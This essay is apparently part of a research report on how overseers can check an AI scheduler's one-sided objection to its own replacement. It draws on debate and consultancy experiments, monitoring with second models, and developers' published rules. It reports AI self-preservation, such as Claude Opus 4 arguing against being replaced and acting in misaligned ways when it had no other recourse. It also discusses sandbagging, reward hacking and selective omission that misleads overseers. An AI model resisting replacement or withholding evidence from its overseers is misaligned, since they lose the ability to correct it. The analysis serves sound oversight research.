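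How much a clean result from the second model lowers the chance of an omission depends on how well that model finds what the scheduler missed. Suppose the scheduler leaves out a strong argument in 30% of its objections, and the second model catches 80% of those omissions and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of an omission from 30% to about 8%. But if the two models tend to miss the same arguments, the second might catch only 30% of the omissions, and a clean result would lower the chance only to 23%. A second copy of the scheduler's own model could easily do that badly, even if it did well on logs in general.

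The hospital cannot measure this from ordinary use, because it never learns about omissions that both models missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had the same difficulty when it searched old test records for agents that had cheated. NIST had people confirm every case it reported, but warned that its search tool could have missed others.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known opportunities to cheat into its tasks, so software can detect automatically whether an agent has used one. This avoids relying on human inspection or model judges, which can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. The hospital could similarly prepare practice logs that contain a strong argument for the overseers, then count how often the scheduler reports it and how often the second model notices when the scheduler leaves it out. The practice logs would have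 to look real, or the models might behave differently with them.

If its developers reward the second model for finding something, it also has an incentive to produce a slightly different argument and call it stronger, which it can nearly always do. The panel should therefore ask whether the new argument would have changed its decision.

### The same model with nothing at stake

As a last check, the hospital starts a new conversation with the model behind the scheduler, gives it the logs and asks for the best case for going back to the previous version. This new copy has the same abilities as the scheduler, but it has no position to defend because it does not see the objection and the hospital removes anything that would tell it which system is its own.

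If the fresh copy reports the near-misses and the scheduler didn't, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, so this is the only one of the four checks that could help expose sandbagging. The hospital would need to test several copies, since a model can give different answers to the same request. If all ten copies mention the near-misses, the scheduler's silence is unlikely to be due to chance, but if only five do, it may well be.

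A difference would still not prove bad faith. The scheduler had two tasks rather than the fresh copy's one, so it may have run out of space or searched less carefully. To allow for this, the hospital could have some of the copies write a complete objection, covering both sides, about a system that is not their own.

A fresh copy with no stake in the outcome may still read the logs and conclude, as the scheduler did, that the current version is better. It would then have to argue against its own view. If Carro and colleagues are right that models are less persuasive when they do this, its case will be weaker than one from a model that agreed with the overseers. It will also overlook whatever its underlying model tends to overlook. If it doesn't see why a cluster of small errors matters, ten copies will probably all miss it too, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

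Hiding the stake may also be difficult, because the logs describe a bed scheduler in detail and a capable model might guess that the system is a copy of itself. The hospital could test this by asking some of the copies, once they finish, which system they think they were writing about.

Unlike the other three checks, this one produces a replacement for the text it examines. If a fresh copy writes a better case for the overseers than the scheduler did, the hospital can give the panel that version along with the objection. The panel would then hear each side from a writer whose only job was to argue for it, and the scheduler would have much less to gain from writing a token case for the overseers.

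## Experiments on judges who hear one side or both from an AI

A panel that reads an AI's objection could hear the overseers' side from a second AI, from the objecting AI itself, or not at all. Researchers have compared versions of all three, mostly by giving judges questions with known answers and counting how often they decide correctly.

### Debate against consultancy

Several studies compare debate, in which a judge hears two AIs argue against each other, with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one. The bed scheduler's objection is like a consultancy in which the panel cannot ask questions.

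Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the AIs could read, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The AIs could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotes were genuine. In a debate, two AIs argued for opposing answers. In a consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

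At the hospital, the AI has seen logs that its overseers haven't, just as the AIs in the experiment had seen stories that the judges hadn't. Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. When the judges were AI models, this made them more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where they heard only one side. If the pattern holds more widely, one-sided objections will become more misleading as AI systems get better at arguing.

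Few people have strong feelings about an unfamiliar story, but a panel may already have a view of the overseers' decision. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who already had views on Covid-19, 34 of them mainstream and 34 sceptical. The judges assessed whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table shows how often judges were right before and after each format.

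| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics by about the same amount. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

In the 140 sessions most relevant to the hospital, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges gave up the right answer in 51% of them. In the 83 sessions where the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, judges switched 75% of the time. Judges could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but a panel that rightly supported the overseers could still easily change its mind after reading a mistaken objection.

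Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges, including on claims about climate change that they did not give to human judges. After a debate on the Covid-19 claims, models that played characters with the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs were right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. That suggested a hospital could safely leave the judging to an AI.

### Human and model judges

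A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reached a less encouraging conclusion about model judges. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, with ten narrower questions on each. Every question had a true and a false answer. Roughly half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

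Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question in three turns of up to 100 words each. The consultant was also Opus 4.5. Each of the 507 human participants took part in only one session, so nobody could carry over lessons from an earlier one.

Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison between the groups is less certain than these changes suggest. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance, and the debate group began with more wrong answers to correct. Debate seems to have helped people, but their final accuracy was not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

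Confident judges were more often correct. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of judgements after a debate were correct, compared with 74% among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A vote that weighted judges' answers by their confidence was correct 46% of the time before the debate and 65% after it.

Discussing the debate did not make judges more accurate; 63% were right before the discussion and 62% after. Disagreement helped the groups that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied because their members held different facts, but these judges had all read the same transcript. A hospital panel whose members have all read the same objection might therefore do as well by voting before any discussion and recording how sure each member is.

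Model judges gave mixed results. The table shows their accuracy before and after a debate when the researchers had not assigned them any beliefs.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90%* |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48%* |

\* The change is statistically significant.

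Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84% to 77%. In another test, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. With a false belief, Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons.

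Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The model judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to gain from debate but could still be talked out of a correct answer. If so, debate should help more in the hospital, because no model could know about the near-misses from its training.

A hospital that used several AI judges would have another problem, because discussion can draw judges towards the majority view whether it is right or wrong. This happened in panels of copies of Sonnet 4. In seven-judge panels that mixed different models, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those judges also played different characters, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models.

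### How much a second voice has to say

Debaters in these studies had to defend whatever answer the researchers gave them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead tested a critic that could agree or disagree with another model's solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. This critic is closer to the hospital's second model, which should be free to report that it found nothing wrong with the objection.

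The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the proposals much less often after hearing a critic, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. A hospital panel could make the same mistake by treating a second AI's report as one more opinion without opening the log entries it cites. With only five pairings, this explanation is tentative, but the hospital could test for both problems in advance.

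Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found something similar with "double consultancy", in which two copies of a model each write a one-sided case without seeing the other's, and a judge reads both. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy.

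These results support giving the panel a separate case for the overseers' decision, written by a fresh copy of the scheduler's model, without a long exchange between the scheduler and the copy. The reason differs from Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for two advocates, which was about who would look for the evidence. In these experiments, both sides could already investigate the questions, and hearing a second side helped a judge make better use of the arguments.

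### One AI that argues both sides

The requirement would have the scheduler write both cases itself. The closest experiment is in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), where 80 people judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true, with 16 in each of five conditions. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. Another saw ChatGPT's explanations of why the claim was true and why it was false, side by side. A third read the Wikipedia passages ChatGPT had used.

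The table shows how often people were right, depending on whether ChatGPT's single explanation gave the correct verdict on the claim. It omits the fifth group, which saw both the passages and the single explanation.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
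| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

People who saw one explanation relied on it too much. When it was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Later studies found similar overreliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on a model's predictions without making decisions more accurate on average.

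Showing both sides reduced this reliance. Accuracy rose by 21 points when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong but fell by 14 points when it was right. Given these figures, two-sided explanations improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time, and ChatGPT was wrong on only 22% of the claims.

The hospital might still want the panel to hear both sides if it considers some errors worse than others. For example, if it thinks overturning a sound decision is three times as bad as keeping a mistaken one, hearing both sides would be worthwhile if more than about 18% of the scheduler's objections were wrong. These thresholds are very rough because each group had so few people, but they show that the requirement could make the panel reject some good objections as well as some bad ones.

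People often chose between the two explanations by asking which was more convincing. That worked poorly when ChatGPT invented support for the false side. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. He was fifth, but ChatGPT's explanation in favour of the claim repeated the false ranking as fact and misled some readers. A scheduler that had to make a strong case for a bad decision might likewise invent an incident, so the panel would need to check the log entries cited on both sides.

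In other cases, ChatGPT argued against the side it had been given. Readers took this as a sign that the side had no good arguments. A weak opposing case from the hospital's scheduler could give the panel the same impression, even if the scheduler had just not looked hard enough. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that models win less often when they argue against their own beliefs, which is another reason for the panel to be cautious about concluding from a weak case that no strong one exists.

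### Arguments or evidence

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind had less favourable results for two-sided explanations. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They ran ten versions of the task, with about 72 people in each, and focused on 280 sentences that their fact-checking AI was unsure about. In one version, people saw two arguments from that AI, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate.

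The two-sided version neither misled people when the AI's own verdict was wrong nor helped them when it was right. Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored it. Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, worked significantly better, raising accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

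This fits poorly with the requirement, which asks for an argument. The panel might do better with the near-miss records themselves than with a paragraph about them. Nobody could read the whole log, so someone would still have to find the relevant entries, and in Jain and colleagues' experiment the AI did that too. Once people had more practice at the task, the AI's selections stopped helping, and showing people its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

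An AI's explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the documents behind each one. People rated the documents as the most useful source in every condition, but used them less when the AI also provided a written explanation. A polished opposing case could have the same effect on a panel, so the hospital might show the panel the log entries before the scheduler's account of them.

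Panel members also have to read what they receive. In two experiments reported in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who received evidence for and against each possible answer, without a recommendation, made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation with an explanation. The first group relied less on wrong advice but was slightly more likely to reject good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement from a similar system. That system showed evidence only to people who asked for it, and they made limited use of it. Panel members could likewise leave an opposing case unread if it were in an appendix.

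A panel may also stop paying attention to a paragraph that appears in every objection. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) provides the first experimental support for this worry. When an AI gave reasons against its own prediction only at moments when users trusted it highly, their over-reliance fell by 10% to 23%. The benefit was smaller when the AI gave such reasons every time, and in one task, users with high trust did worse than if they had never seen any. The hospital could ask for a full opposing case only when the panel has started to accept nearly everything the scheduler says.

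### One-sided arguments and model judges

If the panel were itself an AI, one-sided objections might sway it easily. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 controversial questions about history, politics and religion, each with and without a list of three to seven short arguments for one side.

On direct yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the answer the arguments favoured 13% of the time without the list and 60% with it. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B went from 10% to 43%. The number of arguments made no consistent difference, but unrelated arguments had less effect, so the models were probably responding to what the arguments said and not just trying to agree with whoever had written them.

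The models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. All five stayed almost entirely neutral, with or without the arguments, when the question stated the view and asked them to confirm it with a yes or no. They moved towards the arguments again when asked to say "I agree" or "I disagree". A hospital with an AI judge should therefore test several ways of asking for its verdict.

These shifts look surprising because the models in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* rarely changed their answers. The type of question may explain the difference. A model that has worked out an answer to a factual question has a reason to keep it, whereas the latest argument can have more influence on a controversial question. Whether shorter waits justify less predictable plans is closer to a controversial question. Cisneros-Velarde did not test whether adding the other side's arguments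 would reverse the shift, which is what a hospital would most need to know.

### Stating a case in order to rebut it

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, found that 543 people were more likely to believe a correction about flu vaccination in pregnancy if it raised and rebutted common worries than if it ignored them. An objection that states the overseers' case only to rebut it might also be more likely to be believed. The scheduler could get this effect by choosing a point that is easy to rebut, such as the certification.

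The correction in that experiment was true, so greater persuasiveness led people to the right answer. A mistaken objection might become more persuasive in the same way. The benefit did not clearly depend on whether the message seemed to come from a chatbot or a health authority, so a panel's doubts about AI might not protect it from being persuaded by a mistaken objection.

It is also unclear how far the effect extends to disputes. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, a study of people who watched others argue, calls for experiments on whether accurately restating an opponent's view and then refuting it brings the same advantage. The hospital could reduce the risk by having the scheduler put the overseers' case in a separate section without a rebuttal.

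### What nobody has tested

Most of these experiments used questions with a correct answer, so researchers could tell whether a judge had improved. The hospital's decision depends partly on how much risk to patients is acceptable in return for shorter waits, and people with all the facts could disagree about that. Researchers could still measure how much an objection misleads a panel by comparing the panel's verdict with those of similar panels that have read all the records. Brenner and colleagues used a similar comparison in their study of legal disputes.

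The AIs also had nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Researchers told them which side to argue, or asked for both. The bed scheduler, by contrast, is arguing about its own replacement. Migliarini and colleagues put models in that position, but they did not test whether people who read the models' advice made worse decisions, or whether reading an opposing case would have protected them.

In the experiments where one AI argued both sides, it did not then recommend one of them, whereas an AI writing an objection chooses the evidence for both cases and then tells the panel which should win. The two-sided explanations in Si and colleagues' study also drew on the same Wikipedia passages, so the results provide little evidence about an AI that withholds the best evidence against its own position.

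A direct test would give judges objections to both sound and mistaken decisions. Some judges would read an objection with no opposing case, some would read one with a token case such as the certification, and others would read one that included the near-misses. A fourth group would get the near-misses from a separate AI, to show whether the source matters. If judges overturned more sound decisions after reading the token case than after reading no opposing case, a requirement that the scheduler could meet with a token case would be worse than no requirement.

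## What developers ask of models, and how models have objected in practice

The hospital would have less to do if the developer had already trained the model behind its bed scheduler to object fairly. Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. In these rules, a company can ask for honesty in each statement, balance on divisive public questions, or fairness to the other side when the model is itself a party to the dispute. A model that tells no lies and describes both sides of the abortion debate evenly could still write a one-sided objection to its own replacement.

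### OpenAI's Model Spec

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec covered honesty and balance. The blogger thezvi lists its headings in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, including "Do not lie", "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The scheduler's original objection, which cited only the waiting times, the overrides and the staff's preference, complies with "Do not lie" because every sentence in it is true.

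Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, which also covers an earlier version of the spec, describes a rule closer to what the panel needs. The rule bars models from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. If a user asks about climate policy, for example, the model should give both economic and environmental arguments. But that user wants information, and the model has no side of its own. A model that objects is openly arguing for a side, and it is unclear whether the rule would stop it from leaving out evidence.

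Maginative also reports that companies building on OpenAI's models may not present a model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. An openly one-sided objection seems compatible with that rule, since nobody would take it for neutral. A token opposing case is harder to defend because it implies the scheduler has considered both sides fairly. An honesty rule could therefore prohibit a misleading opposing case even if it doesn't require objections to include an opposing case.

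All three headings in thezvi's list are labelled "user-level". In OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec*, rules at that level are defaults that users, or companies building on the models, can override. This makes sense for everyday work, because people often want help arguing for one side. But if the same labels still apply, a software supplier that told the scheduler to "make a persuasive case" might remove the balance the hospital was counting on.

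OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the risk that a model will misunderstand a task and pursue the wrong goal. A model asked to clean up a computer desktop, for instance, might start deleting things. An objection could rest on the same kind of mistake. The scheduler might think its job is to shorten waits, when the overseers want shorter waits only if patients stay safe. If it had to state their case first, they could spot the misunderstanding before anyone argued about the evidence. The requirement could therefore help even when the AI has no hidden facts to report.

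### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers the company's MAI models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that these models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown. An objection that leaves the overseers free to go ahead is not resistance in the ordinary sense, but a model that learned the rule too broadly might treat any argument as risky and keep quiet about a real mistake. A developer that wants objections should probably say so alongside the ban.

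The draft also forbids models to obfuscate the records of their actions or hide information from human auditors. This rule comes closer than Microsoft's others to what the hospital needs, but the scheduler could obey it and still leave the near-misses out of its objection, as long as it kept its logs open to inspection and answered truthfully if an auditor asked about safety. The panel doesn't know that it should ask about safety. The hospital could reduce this risk by naming the panel members as auditors and having them always ask the scheduler, "What have you found that supports the decision?"

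Other clauses would affect how an objection proceeds:

- Autonomous work must have an agreed stopping point, and a model may not continue past it without new authorisation. A scheduler whose work had ended could not keep sending the panel further arguments.
- Messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. If the hospital used a second model to look for missing arguments, the scheduler would not have to revise its objection on that model's word unless the hospital had said so.
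- A model must fail at a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code.

If the code contained the strongest-case requirement, the last clause would discourage token compliance, because a model that couldn't meet the standard would have to give up rather than fake it. But a model that gave up wouldn't raise its objection at all. Nobody can be sure of having found the strongest case, so a scrupulous model might withhold a sound warning about infectious patients in shared rooms. A developer that adopted the requirement would need to let a model submit an opposing case that it says is incomplete.

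Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft is not yet training its models on these principles. The company plans to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide development from 2027. We therefore can't judge whether the code works from how today's MAI models behave.

The table compares these rules with the proposed requirement, using the scheduler's original objection.

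| Rule | Does the objection break it? |
|---|---|
| Do not lie (OpenAI, earlier version) | No, because every sentence is true |
| Do not steer users by omitting key perspectives (OpenAI, earlier version) | Perhaps, if the rule covers open arguments |
| Do not hide information from human auditors (Microsoft, draft) | Not if auditors can read the logs |
| State the strongest case for the decision (the proposed requirement) | Yes |

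In their accounts of Microsoft's draft, neither Hennis nor Woollacott mentions a duty to state the overseers' side of a disagreement, and the OpenAI rules that Maginative and thezvi describe do not clearly amount to one. This does not prove that no developer has such a rule, because short accounts of long documents leave things out. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, Anthropic says it trained its Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless. It also tests them for even-handedness on politics. A Claude model could meet both standards without ever stating Anthropic's side when the two disagree.

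### Who could write the rule

Microsoft's draft ranks the code first, the policies of "operators" second and the preferences of users third. Operators are the organisations and individuals that build products on the models, so a hospital that set up its own scheduler would be one. It could require an opposing case in its own policy, without waiting for a developer to do so, as long as nothing in the code conflicted with the requirement.

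But the people who write the hospital's policy may be the overseers whose decisions the scheduler disputes. They could also tell it to keep its objections to one sentence, or to stop objecting. Under Microsoft's ranking, only a rule in the code would outrank such an instruction. Hospitals know their own records, so they can reasonably decide whether to require the strongest case, but a model's permission to object at all would be safer in the developer's rules.

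A hospital also needs to know whose rules apply. Hennis explains that Microsoft's code covers MAI models wherever an operator deploys them, but not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. If a supplier moved the scheduler from an MAI model to one of these other models, the code would no longer apply, perhaps without any visible change in the product.

The wording of a rule affects whether anyone can check it. Hennis advises companies to treat the draft as evidence of how models should behave, not as a control, and sees value in clauses specific enough to test, such as the ban on hiding action records. "Search the safety logs and cite the entries that support the decision" is specific enough to test, unlike "Be fair to your overseers". In *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), the Future of Life Institute made a similar criticism of Anthropic's constitution,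 the set of principles it trains Claude on. The institute argued that the document does not spell out the intended behaviour because it leaves the AI to decide how to balance conflicting principles. That criticism concerned a version from May 2023, which Anthropic has since replaced.

The institute also pointed out that Anthropic combines several training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much any one of them shapes the final model. Likewise, if Claude began to state its overseers' case more often after Anthropic adopted a rule on objections, the cause might be the rule or a general change in the model's tone. Researchers would have to compare versions trained with and without the rule to find out which.

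OpenAI argues that public rules give people something concrete to examine, question and improve. If a developer published a rule requiring objections to include the strongest case for the overseers' decision, a hospital panel that received an objection without that case would know that something had gone wrong.

### Claude's arguments against replacement

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) summarises tests that put Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) in fictional scenarios where its operators were about to take it offline and replace it. Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no ethical option, its aversion to shutdown led to misaligned behaviour that Anthropic found concerning.

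The summary doesn't quote Opus 4's arguments or include any reasons the scenarios gave for replacing it. Readers would need both to judge whether Opus 4 treated the decision fairly. A plea that ignored a stated safety problem would be one-sided, but the same plea would be less open to criticism if the scenario gave no reason for the replacement.

A model could find it harder to state the overseers' case fairly when they want to replace it with a model that has different values. The strongest case for that decision includes a case for those values, which the model may reject. If the replacement is only faster or cheaper, the model can state the case for it without arguing for anything it rejects.

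In light of the tests, Anthropic wants to train models to respond better to retirement and also to handle it in ways they find less troubling. It also notes that the models took misaligned actions when they had no other recourse. If so, a channel for objections is useful only if models can get objections through it. A panel that kept returning objections for a stronger statement of the overseers' case would in practice close that channel.

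### Retirement interviews

Since November 2025, Anthropic has committed to interviewing its models when it retires them. The interviewers ask about the model's development and use, and record any preferences it has about future models. Anthropic does not promise to act on the model's preferences. It keeps the transcripts with its own analysis, and preserves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for at least as long as the company exists.

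Anthropic tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was generally neutral about its retirement. The model asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* quotes part of its interview, in which Opus 3 said, "I'm at peace with my own retirement", and that it hoped the lessons of its development would help to create better systems. The passage gives none of Anthropic's reasons for retiring it, which is hardly a failing because Opus 3 was not objecting. For the same reason, the quotation is not an example of an AI describing a decision it opposes.

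Anthropic wants a way of preserving models that is "scalable and equitable", and says Opus 3 raised both concerns in its interviews. Each could count against special treatment for one popular model, because keeping every model available would be expensive and keeping only the favourites might be unfair to the rest. Opus 3 may therefore have volunteered considerations that went against its own advantage, but readers cannot tell without the transcript whether the interviewers brought them up first.

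Anthropic's main reason for retiring models is simple. The cost and complexity of keeping them public rise roughly in line with their number. A company that released four models a year and retired none would be running 20 after five years, at about five times the cost of the first year's four. A model that objected to its retirement could state this case fairly in a few sentences:

> Anthropic is retiring me because every model it keeps available adds to its costs and makes it harder to offer new ones. It is keeping my weights, so it could bring me back if this proved to be a mistake.

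Anthropic would probably accept that as a fair statement of its position, so it would pass Rapoport's first step. It might not be the strongest case, which could depend on figures the company holds, such as how few people still used the model or how much the company could earn by using the model's computers for other work. Unlike the hospital's overseers, who lack facts that the AI has, the overseers in a retirement have most of the facts and can make their own best case without the model's help. The requirement would still test whether the model had understood the decision, but it would be much less likely to reveal new evidence.

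### Reading the published record

The two interviews are too few to show how often models object. Even if the two models were a random sample and half of all retiring models objected, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither did. Both interviews also come from a single company, whose commitments the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called steps beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

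Each of these statements was also a response to a prompt. Before Opus 3 gave the answer quoted above, Anthropic had told it how people had used it and responded to it. Anthropic warns that such answers can depend on the context, on whether the model believes the interview is legitimate and on how far it trusts the company. A model's role can also matter, as Migliarini and colleagues found when they tested models' advice on replacement. The same model could therefore answer calmly in an interview and plead in a fictional test, without either response showing what it would write to a hospital panel unprompted.

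The developer chooses what to publish, so the reader is in the same position as the panel. A company can select one gracious sentence from a long interview, just as the scheduler selected its waiting times. Nothing in the Opus 3 post suggests that Anthropic did this, and the company's account of Opus 4 includes behaviour that reflects badly on the model, but readers cannot tell from one quotation what the rest of the interview contained.

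Opus 3's essays may become a better record in this respect. When Anthropic asked about its preferences, the model said it wanted to keep sharing its reflections, and the company gave it a newsletter for at least three months of weekly posts. Staff review each essay before posting it but do not edit it, and they say they will rarely veto one. If Opus 3 disputed one of Anthropic's decisions in the newsletter, readers could see the whole argument and check whether it gave the company's reasons. They would still need to know how many essays Anthropic had vetoed.

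Outsiders would need the full text of an AI's objection, the overseers' reasons in their own words and the records the AI could have consulted to judge whether it had objected fairly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's file on the paper records dispute came close to providing this for a human dissenter, because it set the employee's arguments beside the panel's findings. Developers would also have to say how many objections they had received and how they chose which to release. Anthropic already preserves its interview transcripts, so it could let outside researchers read all of them and count how many models objected and how many of those stated the company's case.
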